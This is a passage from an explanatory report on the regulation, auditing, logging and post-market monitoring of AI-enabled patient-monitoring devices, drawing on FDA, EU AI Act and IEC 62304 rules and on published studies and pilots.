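| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, according to the team. Better testing before sale might have found the problems behind these early recalls.

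In the same study, recalled devices whose FDA public summaries reported no clinical validation had an average of 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on past data and 2.0 for those with prospective trials. After adjustment for type of manufacturer, year and specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which accounted for 92% of recall events.

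These figures show an association, and missing validation may not be the cause. A company that skips clinical studies may also be careless about software testing. Large listed companies may sell more units, so more users can discover a fault. A summary may also leave out a clinical study that the maker did. When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked the US health department about the study, a spokesperson could not confirm its numbers.

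Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar but weaker result in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which makers had recalled 43. Their sample overlaps heavily with the first study's, so the two studies are not independent.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
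| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rates differ threefold, but the gap shrinks after adjustment. For a typical device with no problem reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a validation study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Part of the shrinkage may be because Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users had reported. If poor validation leads to those problems, the adjustment removes some of its effect. Clinical validation probably helps prevent recalls, but neither study is enough to establish by how much.

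Ren and colleagues found a higher recall rate for products that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for standalone software (2.1%). This matters for patient monitoring because a model often comes with its own sensor. The combined products have more parts that can fail, so the difference doesn't show that their models are worse.

In the problem reports for recalled devices, the most common category was how people used the product (12 devices), followed by software operation (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). The team emphasises use-related problems, although the three counts are nearly equal. The counts still support including staff behaviour in the failure table alongside sensors and code.

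Radiology accounted for 692 of the 903 devices, so both studies provide only indirect evidence about patient monitors. Problem reports are also incomplete. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither the American nor the European report database that the team searched. A missed deterioration is even less likely to be reported, because staff may see only a patient who became ill without warning. To tell a model's error from an unpredictable event, an investigator needs to know the model's inputs and the score it returned.

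## Auditability: reconstructing how a model was made and what it did

After a missed deterioration, an investigator can recover the model's inputs and score only if the monitor stored them and the maker kept the version that was running at the time. Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can reconstruct, from records, how the maker built a model and what the model did in a given case. Regulators and engineers also use three neighbouring words, often loosely:

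- Traceability means that the records are linked, so that an auditor can go from a score to the model version that produced it, and from there to its training data.
- Explainability means that a person can understand why the model gave a particular output.
- Transparency means that the maker discloses how the device works, and how well, to hospitals, patients or the public.

### An opaque model with full records and a readable formula without them

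Suppose two companies sell alarms for ward patients. One uses a neural network with five million parameters and has kept every dataset, every version of its code and a log of every score. The other uses a weighted sum of heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen and prints the three weights in the manual, but has lost the hospital recordings it used to fit them.

| | Network with full records | Formula without its training data |
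|---|---|---|
| Can an auditor link the model to its data? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor reconstruct how the company built it? | Yes | Only in part |
| Can an auditor replay one alarm? | Yes | Yes, if the ward kept the readings |
| Can a nurse see why the alarm sounded? | No | Yes |
| Can the public see how it works? | Only if the company publishes it | Yes |

The formula is better for the nurse, who can see at once that a fast pulse raised the score, but the network is better for an auditor who doubts the company's test results. The network's records show whether any test patient was also in the training set, which nobody can check for the formula any more. The formula's maker could make up for much of this loss by testing the formula on new patients, and could even refit its three weights on a modest new dataset. A company that lost the data behind five million parameters would have to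 start again.

A small model is not automatically transparent. Edwards' secret formula for the Hypotension Prediction Index is an example.

### Records of how the maker built the software

IEC 62304 is the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software. It applies to development and maintenance, but not to the validation and final release of the device (IEC, 2006). The standard covers requirements, design, testing, risk control, configuration management (knowing which version of each part went into a release) and the handling of reported problems. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide*, makers sort their software into classes A, B and C by the harm a failure could cause, and higher classes need more rigorous development. When choosing a class, makers must assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute notes that they tend to overlook that this assumption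 applies only to classification.

Makers must turn each risk control into a software requirement and then verify it. For the ward model that uses blood lactate, one chain of records might look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An old lactate value makes the score too low |
| Risk control | Tell staff when the score rests on old data |
| Software requirement | If the latest lactate value is missing or more than 12 hours old, mark the score as incomplete |
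| Code | The function that checks the lactate value before scoring |
| Test | Submit a patient without a lactate value and check that the mark appears |

An auditor can follow the chain in both directions to find risk controls without tests, which may not work, and code without requirements, which may do something that nobody has assessed. Here every row has an entry, but the test covers only a missing value, not an old one. An auditor who only checks that each row is filled in would miss the gap.

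Machine learning is hard to fit into such a chain. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine-learning device as software with large parts that other software, the training procedure, generates from data. No programmer wrote the individual weights, so no requirement corresponds to any one of them. Regulators therefore examine the training data and the training procedure as well as the finished model, and the maker has to link a performance requirement to a dataset, a version of the training code, a file of weights and a test report.

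A revised IEC 62304 will not settle this soon. The current version dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft of a second edition and was preparing another draft, so publication may be delayed until 2029. An earlier attempt at a revision was withdrawn around the start of 2022. According to IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 working draft replaces the three classes with two levels and puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

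### Records of the data and the model version

The notified bodies go further than IEC 62304 on data. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the maker describes every data source, such as the clinics and devices, and keeps the training, tuning and test sets under version control. They ask the same about all the software that processed the data, including its libraries, since a new version of a filtering library can change every heart rate in a dataset without anyone editing a recording. They also ask how the maker checks that annotators are competent and remain able and willing to do the work throughout. A careful maker would keep each cardiologist's reading of an ECG as well as the agreed label, so that an auditor can see which cases were disputed.

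The AI Act will turn part of this into law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the full list in Article 10. The list covers where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. Makers must also state what they assume the data measure. For a model trained on transfers to intensive care, they would have to write down their assumption that a transfer means the patient deteriorated, which an auditor could then challenge.

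Article 10 applies only to the test data if the maker did not train a model. An engineer who takes every constant in a blood pressure formula from the literature would therefore have less to document than one who fits them to patients' recordings. The first engineer still needs to record the source of each constant, because a reviewer will ask for it.

A maker may be unable to recreate a model even with the original data and code, because training usually starts from random numbers and two runs can end with different weights. The maker should therefore archive the released weights file with a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it.

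Patients' rights can conflict with keeping a complete archive. Team-NB and IG-NB ask what the maker does when a patient withdraws consent for the use of their data. If the maker deletes the recordings, no one can rebuild the original training set exactly. The maker can at least record when it removed a patient's data and which model versions had used them.

All these records belong to the maker's quality system, so one archive under ISO 13485 can serve both markets. When the US adopted that standard in 2026, it also ended an exemption that had let companies withhold internal audit reports from FDA inspectors.

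### What a log needs to replay one alarm

Development records don't show what the model did on a particular night. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record, called MedLog, that software would create every time a medical AI model runs. They modelled it on syslog, the common format in which computers and network equipment record events. A MedLog record has nine fields, and an auditor needs five of them to replay an alarm:

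| Field | Example for the ward model | Needed for replay |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time of the calculation and an event number | Yes |
| Model | Version of the model | Yes |
| User | The hourly task that called the model | No |
| Target | The patient's code | Yes |
| Inputs | Vital signs and lactate | Yes |
| Internal artifacts | Confidence or importance scores | No |
| Outputs | The score shown to staff | Yes, for comparison |
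| Outcomes | A new blood test or a transfer to intensive care | No |
| Feedback | A nurse's note that the alarm was false | No |

Each lactate value in the model's inputs should include its unit and the time of the blood sample. Without the time, an auditor cannot tell a fresh result from yesterday's.

None of the nine fields is specifically for the alarm settings, which an auditor also needs. BEACON, a system that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, sounds an alarm when a score passes a threshold and then stays silent for a set period. The silent period grows longer for patients who remain at high risk. A high score without an alarm may therefore be what the designers intended. To check, an auditor needs the threshold, the silencing rule and the time of the previous alarm.

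BEACON also computes almost 600 features from 25 clinical variables to predict circulatory failure, many of them summaries of the patient's recent history. The team stored pointers to the hospital's database instead of copying all this into each record. That saves space, but the replay is exact only if nobody later corrects the stored values or moves them to a new system.

### The AI Act's logging duties

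From August 2028, Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk medical devices to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people to identify risks, monitor the device after sale and supervise its operation in the hospital. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For a patient monitor, it requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". Until a standard defines this level, each maker must agree on it with its notified body. A log that records only alarms should not be enough, since it would omit patients for whom no alarm sounded.

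Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of hospitals for the logs they control. Data protection law may set a different period. The maker must keep the technical documentation for ten years. So if a family complains a year after a death, the maker will still have the full account of how it built the model, but may have lawfully deleted the logs showing what the model did at the time. A sensible maker would keep logs longer, at least for patients who deteriorated.

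Authorities can demand access to the logs that a maker controls. The instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how the hospital can collect, store and interpret logs.

The Commission may still relax the AI Act's logging duties, among others, where device law gives equivalent protection. It must decide by 2 August 2027. The MDCG (2025) treats automatic logs as an addition to device law and expects them to help manufacturers detect bias that premarket tests missed. That makes it difficult to argue that device law already gives equivalent protection.

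### What four pilots of the global log found

The 2026 revision of the MedLog proposal reports four pilots:

| Site | What the model does | Patients | Records | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicts organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | Risk scores fell as laboratory results aged |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts severe tetanus from a finger sensor | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
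| San Diego | A language model extracts facts for sepsis quality reports | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | AUROC, 0.646 overall, fell by up to 0.084 in severe weather |

The Bern result is the most useful for patient monitoring. Noori and colleagues found that, among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to treat old results as a good sign, as a model can with missing ones. To a doctor watching the score fall, the patient would have seemed to be improving.

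BEACON's developers had anticipated this effect and tested for it before deployment. They found it to be minor, but their test left out moments when blood pressure or lactate data were missing, which is when the problem occurs. The log also supported staff's observation that alarms clustered just after admission. About 16.5% of them came in the first hour, when doctors are already busy with the patient, and the hospital stopped sending alerts to physicians during that hour.

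Log evidence can also be ambiguous. After a BEACON alarm, the chance of a new lactate test within four hours was 74%, compared with 60% at other times. The alarm may have prompted doctors to order the test, or they may have noticed for themselves the deterioration that triggered it.

In Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. Those records could be used to study false alarms, but there were none for patients whom the model wrongly classified as safe. Noori and colleagues suggest saving space by storing detailed records only when a risk trigger fires, but this has the same weakness. To investigate missed events, a hospital also needs at least the inputs and scores from periods when no trigger fired.

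The "global" part of the proposal remains untested. Each pilot adapted the record to its own hospital, and the team acknowledges that common standards for exchanging the data still have to be agreed. A hospital can start using the record on its own, but comparing a monitor's performance between hospitals requires cooperation from the companies that supply the record systems and the models.

### Storage and privacy

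A 20-bed ward that scores each patient hourly creates 175,200 records a year, which would fit on a phone even with all the vital signs attached. Raw signals take far more space. One ECG channel sampled 250 times a second at two bytes per sample produces 43 MB per patient per day, or about 315 GB a year for the ward. Exactly replaying a model that takes in the whole waveform requires those samples. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals record everything during pilots and after major updates, then switch to sampling, and keep summaries longer than the details.

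Privacy is the harder limit, because the records combine a patient's health data with data on how individual doctors and nurses behaved. Staff may resist the system if they expect managers to count the alarms they ignored. Noori and colleagues recommend restricting access by role, storing references to data instead of copies, and removing identities before hospitals pool their records. They also warn that attackers could use detailed logs to copy the model or to work out whose data trained it.

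### Auditing one missed alarm

Neither the AI Act nor the notified bodies' questionnaire sets out steps for investigating a single event, but the records they call for suggest an order for those steps. Suppose a nurse finds a ward patient in shock at 03:40 after the monitor has been silent all night. The maker investigates, and the notified body's auditor then checks the event and the investigation.

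1. The auditor establishes the facts from the patient's hospital record. A blood sample taken at 03:50 had a lactate of 4.6 mmol/L. The maker claims warnings up to eight hours ahead, so the relevant period starts at 19:40.
2. The log contains a score for every hour, falling from 0.31 at 20:00 to 0.21 at 03:00. The alarm threshold was 0.40. Had scores been missing, the auditor would have turned to the sensor, the network or the server.
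3. The checksum of the model in the hospital matches that of the approved release, and the threshold is the one the maker recommends.
4. The auditor has the maker run the archived version on the logged inputs. It returns the same scores, so the software behaved as released.
5. The auditor compares the logged inputs with the hospital's own systems. The vital signs match. The lactate value, 1.4 mmol/L, came from a sample taken at 09:00 the previous day and was 18 hours old by 03:00.
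6. The maker repeats the 03:00 calculation with a lactate of 4.6 instead of 1.4. The score rises to 0.52, and the alarm would have sounded.
7. The auditor returns to the development records and finds the requirement to mark a score as incomplete when lactate is more than 12 hours old. The test had covered only a missing value, and the software never checked the age of a value that was present.
8. The maker searches the logs for other patients whose scores rested on old results, to find out how many it may have failed to warn about.

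The auditor would record the untested requirement as a nonconformity, and the maker would have to correct the software and warn hospitals in the meantime. If every input had been fresh and correct, one miss would be weak evidence of a fault, because a monitor with a detection rate of 85% misses 15 events in 100 even when it works as declared. The auditor would then ask whether this and other hospitals had more misses than the declared rate predicts.

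A readable formula would have saved the auditor little work. The auditor could have calculated the effect of the lactate value by hand instead of asking the maker to rerun the model, but the other steps would have been the same.

### Whether the model itself should be readable

The auditor in this example never learned how the network weighs lactate against heart rate. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that medicine should not accept models this opaque. They want models that people can understand from their structure, such as a risk formula with a handful of variables or a model that compares a patient with typical past cases. Doctors can check whether such a model agrees with medical knowledge, and auditors can find its errors more easily. An opaque model may rely on an accidental pattern that nobody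 notices until it harms someone. Petersen and colleagues cite a system that diagnosed hip fractures mostly from patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray.

The evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones is thinner. Bektaş and Gönen cite a model that predicted tumour volume from groups of genes at least as accurately as a standard opaque method, with far fewer features. That result may not carry over to monitoring, because gene activity is a table of numbers that biologists have already sorted into groups, while a pulse wave has no such labels. Bektaş and Gönen also count some neural networks as interpretable if they have a readable layer on top. A doctor can read that layer, but can't see how the network below it turned the signal into the quantities the layer uses.

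A common compromise keeps the opaque model and explains its outputs afterwards, for example with attribution methods that score each input's influence. Bektaş and Gönen object that these explanations are approximations and can be inconsistent or misleading. An explanation simple enough for a nurse to follow must differ from the model in some cases, and the nurse can't tell which ones. A language model's written account of its reasoning has a similar weakness, because it may omit the findings that led to the decision.

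*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses emergency patients by answering a series of fixed questions, such as whether to order a particular test. At each step it logs the question, the information available, the probability of each option and the rule that turned the probabilities into an action. On 546 past admissions it was right 86.5% of the time. For one patient with a blood clot in the lung, the log shows the probability of the correct diagnosis rising from 0.45 to 0.96 after a chest scan.

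A work-up takes about two seconds, so a reviewer can remove a result and rerun the work-up. When the team removed two blood tests for pancreatitis, accuracy in patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points, while removing the scans made no difference. The system's decision model is opaque, and the experiment does not show why it relies on those tests. But the measured dependence is a property of the model, so it is firmer evidence than a written explanation. The auditor of the missed alarm tested the lactate value the same way.

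Defenders of opaque models hold that good testing is enough. Doctors used anaesthetic gases for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could observe what the gases did. On this view, a monitor that detects deterioration reliably in independent trials should be accepted, and demanding an interpretable model would sacrifice accuracy for reassurance.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a model's inputs change when a hospital switches laboratory systems, while a drug's composition does not, and a test covers only the conditions that the testers included. In Bern, the developers tested for the right problem but underestimated it, and it became apparent from the log only after doctors were already receiving the alerts. In a short formula, a term that lowered the predicted risk as the lactate result aged would have been visible before the model was used on any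 patient, but in this model the effect was hidden because it was spread over almost 600 features.

The AI Act requires that hospitals can interpret a system's output and use it properly, but it requires technical means of explaining the output only "where applicable". The law does not require the model itself to be readable. Petersen and colleagues found that earlier rules already called for transparency and explainability, but that the degree required was uncertain and assessments varied between auditing bodies. Neither a readable model nor an opaque one is therefore certain to satisfy a given notified body.

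A readable model is the better choice when it is as accurate as an opaque one on new patients, because reading it can help the maker find errors. The choice is harder when the opaque model is more accurate. If an opaque alarm detects 85% of deteriorations and a readable one 80%, the readable one misses 50 more patients in every 1,000 who deteriorate. Choosing it would be justified only if reading the formula prevented more harm than those missed warnings caused, and a maker can estimate that only by testing both models on the same patients.

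## Changes after approval and monitoring in use

A comparison of two models on the same patients applies only to the versions compared and to patients, sensors and staff like those in the study. All of these change after release, and not always because the maker or anyone else decided to change them.

### How evidence lapses

Retraining changes a model's parameters, so the old test results no longer describe its performance. Average accuracy may rise while accuracy for one group of patients falls. The model's inputs change when a sensor is replaced or when the filter inside an existing sensor is updated. The monitor's maker may never hear about a filter update.

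A change in the patient mix can make alarms less accurate even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 time windows, about 15% of alarms were right. If the hospital starts using that monitor on healthier patients, and the share of windows containing an event falls from 2% to 1%, 8% of alarms will be right.

The model's warnings also change how doctors act, which can change what its input data mean. Suppose doctors start to order a lactate test whenever the alarm sounds. A fresh lactate result, which in the training data meant that a doctor was already worried, may now only mean that the alarm sounded.

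A change to an approved device seldom invalidates all of its evidence. After a change of sensor, the maker has to show again that the heart rate readings agree with an ECG, but a trial of how nurses respond to the alarm stays relevant if the alarm is as accurate as before. Makers can largely decide before the first sale which tests they would repeat after a change.

### The FDA's change control plans

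In the US, a maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise planned changes together with the device, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and the current edition in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the later edition, which has the same three parts and example scenarios as the earlier one.

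The plan opens with the description of modifications. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker states whether software or people will carry out each update, how often, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own. Hospital-specific versions take more work to test, because results from one hospital then provide little evidence about the model running at another.

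The modification protocol is the longest part. For every planned change it covers four subjects:

- how the maker will collect new data and keep the test data away from the developers;
- which parts of the model it may retrain, and what triggers retraining;
- how it will test the result, with acceptance limits fixed in advance;
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor performance afterwards.

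The FDA wants testers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If they compared it only with the previous version, small losses could add up. For example, if the maker allowed a loss of two percentage points per update, five updates could lower the detection rate from 85% to 75%, and each would pass.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, switching to a sensor with a weaker signal or lowering the alarm threshold might each be acceptable, but doing both could produce more false alarms than a ward can handle.

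Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker doesn't have to make the planned changes, but it must follow the plan if it does. A significant change that departs from the plan probably needs a new submission. A device changed in breach of the plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" legally, so the agency can seize it. Competitors who use the device as a predicate must compare their product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, which prevents later clearances from relying on updates that no reviewer examined.

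### What a plan cannot cover

Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA generally also wants them to stay within the indications for use, meaning the condition and patients the device is for, but it may accept a compatible new component.

In one of the agency's hypothetical scenarios, an intensive-care monitor detects the onset of physiological instability, and its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the detection rate stays within a set margin of the original. After one retraining, the maker notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The new claim might be true and useful, but it needs a new submission because the plan contained no agreed method for testing predictions.

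A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the maker carries it out. In another scenario, a company retrains ventilator software as agreed but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

### A worked example: a second sensor

The FDA says that adding new sources of the same type of input may be suitable for a predetermined change control plan. Its example is a skin-lesion app that the maker extends to phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker of a patient monitor could likewise extend it to new sensors that meet a minimum specification.

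The heartbeat algorithm in intensive care reads optical finger sensor A and sounds an alarm when the heart slows dangerously. Its maker expects hospitals to want sensor B, from another company. The maker's plan allows any finger sensor that uses the same wavelengths and takes at least 100 samples a second. The protocol requires 400 new patients, each with one slow-heart episode, to wear both sensors at once, with an ECG as the reference. Because every patient wears both, the model can't learn to tell sick patients from healthy ones by their sensor. All the figures in this example are invented.

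| Measure | Limit in the plan | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate: retrained model on B against original model on A | 95% interval of the difference stays above −5 points | −2.0 points (−4.8 to +0.8) | Pass |
| Detection rate on A: retrained model against original | Interval stays above −2 points | +0.5 points (−1.0 to +2.0) | Pass |
| Extra false alarms on B, per patient per day | Interval stays below 0.5 | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.4) | Pass |
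| Share of time without a usable signal on B | At most 5% | 8% | Fail |

The original model on A caught 352 of the 400 episodes and the retrained model on B caught 344. Twenty episodes were caught only on A and 12 only on B, so the difference is (12 − 20)/400, or −2.0 points. Because the same patients wore both sensors, the uncertainty depends on the episodes where the results disagree:

standard error = √(20 + 12 − (12 − 20)²/400) / 400 = 1.4 points

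With 200 patients and the same proportions, the interval would run from −5.9 to +1.9 and the update would fail, so the plan has to fix the number of patients as well as the limit. The study is expensive because, if one intensive-care patient in ten has such an episode, about 4,000 patients must wear both sensors. A wider margin would make the study smaller, but the maker would then have to persuade the FDA that losing, say, eight episodes in 100 is acceptable to gain a second supplier.

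The second row protects hospitals that never buy sensor B, since retraining on B could make the model worse on A.

The maker cannot release the update because the signal was missing too often. The FDA expects the protocol to require the maker to record such a failure and withhold the change. However, the maker may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A faulty batch of adhesive might qualify. Retesting needs care because a sensor that should fail but has a 10% chance of passing by luck has a 19% chance of passing over two attempts. The maker should establish the cause before it sees any new results, and then retest on new patients.

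If the retest succeeds, the maker updates the instructions, tells hospitals what changed and tracks alarms from each sensor type separately. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version. Software is easy to roll back, but a hospital that has thrown away its A sensors would then have a monitor that can't read its remaining sensors.

A sensor that detects heartbeats from vibrations of the chest would be outside this plan, however well it performed.

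### Planned changes in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not provide for such a plan. Under section 4.10 of its Annex IX, a maker needs the notified body's approval for changes to a certified device that could affect its safety, its performance or the conditions for its use. Makers usually call these significant changes, and sensor B would be one.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after what it calls a "substantial modification". But makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale can specify changes in advance. These changes are not substantial modifications if the notified body checked them at the first assessment and they are in the technical documentation. The 2025 FAQ from the MDCG and the AI Board connects the two laws by advising that such changes should not count as changes to the certified device under section 4.10 either.

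That answer would give European makers something close to the American plan, but it is not binding, and the AI Act's high-risk rules reach medical devices only in August 2028. The provision on changes specified in advance also refers to systems that continue to learn, whereas the monitor in the example is frozen and its engineers retrain it by hand. A planned retraining of a frozen model should still qualify, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes not foreseen in the first assessment, but the maker would need its notified body to agree.

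The two concepts may also differ for unplanned changes. The MDCG stresses that the AI Act's term is independent of device law. When the MDCG wrote the FAQ, it was waiting for Commission guidelines on the term. Until those guidelines are issued, the same update could be substantial under one law but not the other.

The MDCG also expected future EU guidance on these plans to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The IMDRF has since completed that work. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) has the same three parts as the FDA's guidance, keeps changes within the intended use and does not allow any that miss their acceptance limits. The document sets out principles, and the forum warns that some jurisdictions may not accept such plans, and that others may disagree on which changes require a new submission and therefore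 on which changes belong in a plan. It also suggests submitting the plan with the first change to a marketed device, so that preparing it does not delay the launch.

For now, a company selling the same monitor in the US and Europe could release the sensor update in the US under its plan while waiting for European approval. It would then have two versions in use, and complaints or performance figures from one market would only partly apply to the other.

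The AI Act could also make it cheaper for a maker to leave an ageing model alone than to improve it. The MDCG reasons that units already in use come under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the start date. It wrote this when the date was August 2027, and the same reasoning would now apply to August 2028.

### What hospitals can watch without a reference

On most wards nobody measures the truth often enough to recalculate a model's accuracy every week. Several other things are available from the monitor's logs at almost no cost:

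- the share of time without a usable signal, for each type of sensor;
- the average, spread and missing share of each input, and the age of the laboratory values;
- the distribution of the scores and the number of alarms;
- the patients' ages and diagnoses;
- how long staff take to respond.

The ward alarm with 15% correct alarms sounds about 55 times a day on 20 beds with hourly scores. If the hourly scores were independent, the daily count would stay between 34 and 76 (three standard deviations either way) on nearly all days. Real counts vary more because a sick patient sets off alarms hour after hour, so the hospital should base its limits on its own counts from past weeks.

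An alarm count of 90 is a reason to investigate. The ward may have sicker patients, in which case the alarm is working as intended, or a sensor may have a new filter. Splitting the count by sensor and by patient group usually narrows down the cause.

The reverse case, in which a model misses patients while its scores and alarm counts look normal, is worse. This can happen when a new drug changes what a given heart rate means, and only a comparison with a reference can reveal it. Routine care provides references for some monitors, such as the cuff readings that nurses take from patients who also wear a continuous blood pressure sensor. But nurses take more readings when they are worried, so these comparisons overrepresent unstable patients.

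### How delay and treatment distort the figures

If a model predicts kidney injury within seven days, a report that includes yesterday's alarms will count some of them as false before the injury has had time to develop. The hospital should score only patients whose seven days are over, so any fault will go undetected for at least a week, and for longer if events are rare.

Treatment causes a larger error, and waiting does not correct it. Suppose that 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without help. The alarm flags 85 of them and 200 patients who would have been fine. Staff act in time to prevent 40 of the deteriorations, and they also treat 50 of the 200 patients who needed no help.

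| How the hospital counts events | Detection rate | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without help | 85% | 30% |
| Only deteriorations that happened | 75% | 16% |
| Deteriorations, plus any patient staff treated after an alarm | 90% | 47% |

The middle row omits the 40 successes, so the model looks worse as staff respond better. The last row counts every treated false alarm as a success, so a model that led staff to treat everyone would look excellent. In this case the true figures lie between the two, but the hospital can't calculate them from its records because it doesn't know which treated patients would have deteriorated without treatment.

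Retraining on these records makes things worse. The 40 patients whom staff rescued appear in them as patients with alarming signs who stayed well, so the next version learns to give such patients lower scores. A maker can record which patients had both an alarm and a treatment and leave them out, but most of the patients left out are the kind the model is meant to identify. Running the new version alongside the old one without showing its alarms doesn't solve the problem, because staff still act on the old version's alarms. Records from wards randomly chosen to go without the alarm would avoid the problem, and withholding the alarm is easiest to defend before a trial has proved that it helps.

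### Who has to watch

In the US, the maker is mainly responsible for monitoring a device in use. The FDA expects makers with a change control plan to track adverse events and performance as they release updates, and asks how they will detect a decline in performance in one group of patients. For devices without a plan, its requests for performance monitoring are in its broader draft guidance on AI.

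In the EU, device law already requires makers to run a surveillance system. From August 2028, the AI Act will require a monitoring plan specific to the AI, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. According to the MDCG, hospitals will also have to monitor how the system operates and inform the maker where relevant.

It makes sense for the hospital and the maker to share the duty of monitoring, because neither can do it alone. The hospital knows which patients deteriorated and when it replaced its sensors, but it may see too few events to tell a fault from chance. The maker can compare 50 hospitals but often doesn't know what happened to the patients. Unless the purchase contract specifies who sends which data to whom, both can meet their formal duties without either calculating how often the model detects deterioration.

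### What the FDA has asked, and what logs have measured

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) shows how unsettled the monitoring of AI devices in use is. The agency observed that makers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing hospital. It listed changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs, infrastructure, user behaviour and clinical guidelines as causes of drift. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

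The FDA's questions cover how companies measure safety and reliability in use, which data they rely on, how they divide the work between experts and software, what prompts them to investigate further and how they respond when performance falls. The FDA was most interested in methods that clinics already use at scale. It proposed no policy, and its questions do not mention the hardest problem for a deterioration alarm, which is events that the alarm prevented.

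The logging pilots described earlier offer two measurements of performance in use. The New York model's AUROC dropped during severe weather, which is a real loss under changed conditions, but the loss may not last once the weather improves, and that model doesn't monitor patients. The Bern model tended to give low risks to patients with old laboratory results. This was probably a flaw from the start rather than drift, but it affects more patients if a hospital begins to test less often. Neither pilot followed a patient alarm for years to measure how quickly its accuracy declined, and a maker would need that figure to decide how often to retest its alarm.

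## Compact models built on physics: what they simplify and what they do not

A manufacturer that switches its monitor to a new sensor has to collect new recordings, whether the monitor runs a short formula or a large neural network. Engineers who favour small models built on known physics accept this, but argue that such models make other evidence easier to produce. They tend to describe these models as small, physical and transparent, though a model can have one of these properties without the others.

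### Few parameters, physical structure and readability

A compact model has few enough parameters that engineers can examine and test each one. A physics-motivated model uses a known physical or physiological equation in its structure or its training. A readable model lets a person follow the calculation from input to output.

The textbook formula for converting a pulse oximeter's light readings to oxygen saturation has two constants, is based on the physics of light absorption, and is simple enough for a nurse to work out on paper. The Hypotension Prediction Index is small compared with a neural network, but it contains no equation of blood flow, and its formula is secret.

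A network can also have readable parts without any physiology in it. Huang, Sun and Hu (2026), in *Frequency Selective Neural Networks as a Foundation Architecture for Time Series Learning*, built a network from filters of the form

H(f) = 1 / (1 + 2α(f − f₀)²)

where f is a frequency in the signal, f₀ is the frequency that the filter passes in full, and α sets how narrow the filter is. Training adjusts f₀ and α, so an engineer can read off which frequencies the network uses. On ECGs, the filters settled on meaningful bands such as that of the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract. But the equation describes a filter and not a heart, and the weights that mix the filtered signals have no such meaning.

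Building physics into a model can be a reason to make it larger. *Machine learning in cardiovascular flows modeling* (2019) describes networks that estimate arterial pressure from MRI scans of blood flow and are trained with a penalty for breaking the equations of flow. Larger networks were generally more accurate, which suggests that the equations kept them from overfitting.

### Where engineers put the equation

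In the simplest case, the model is just a physical equation, and engineers fit only its constants, as in the formula that estimates blood pressure from pulse transit time. Every output follows the equation, for every patient, because the software calculates nothing else.

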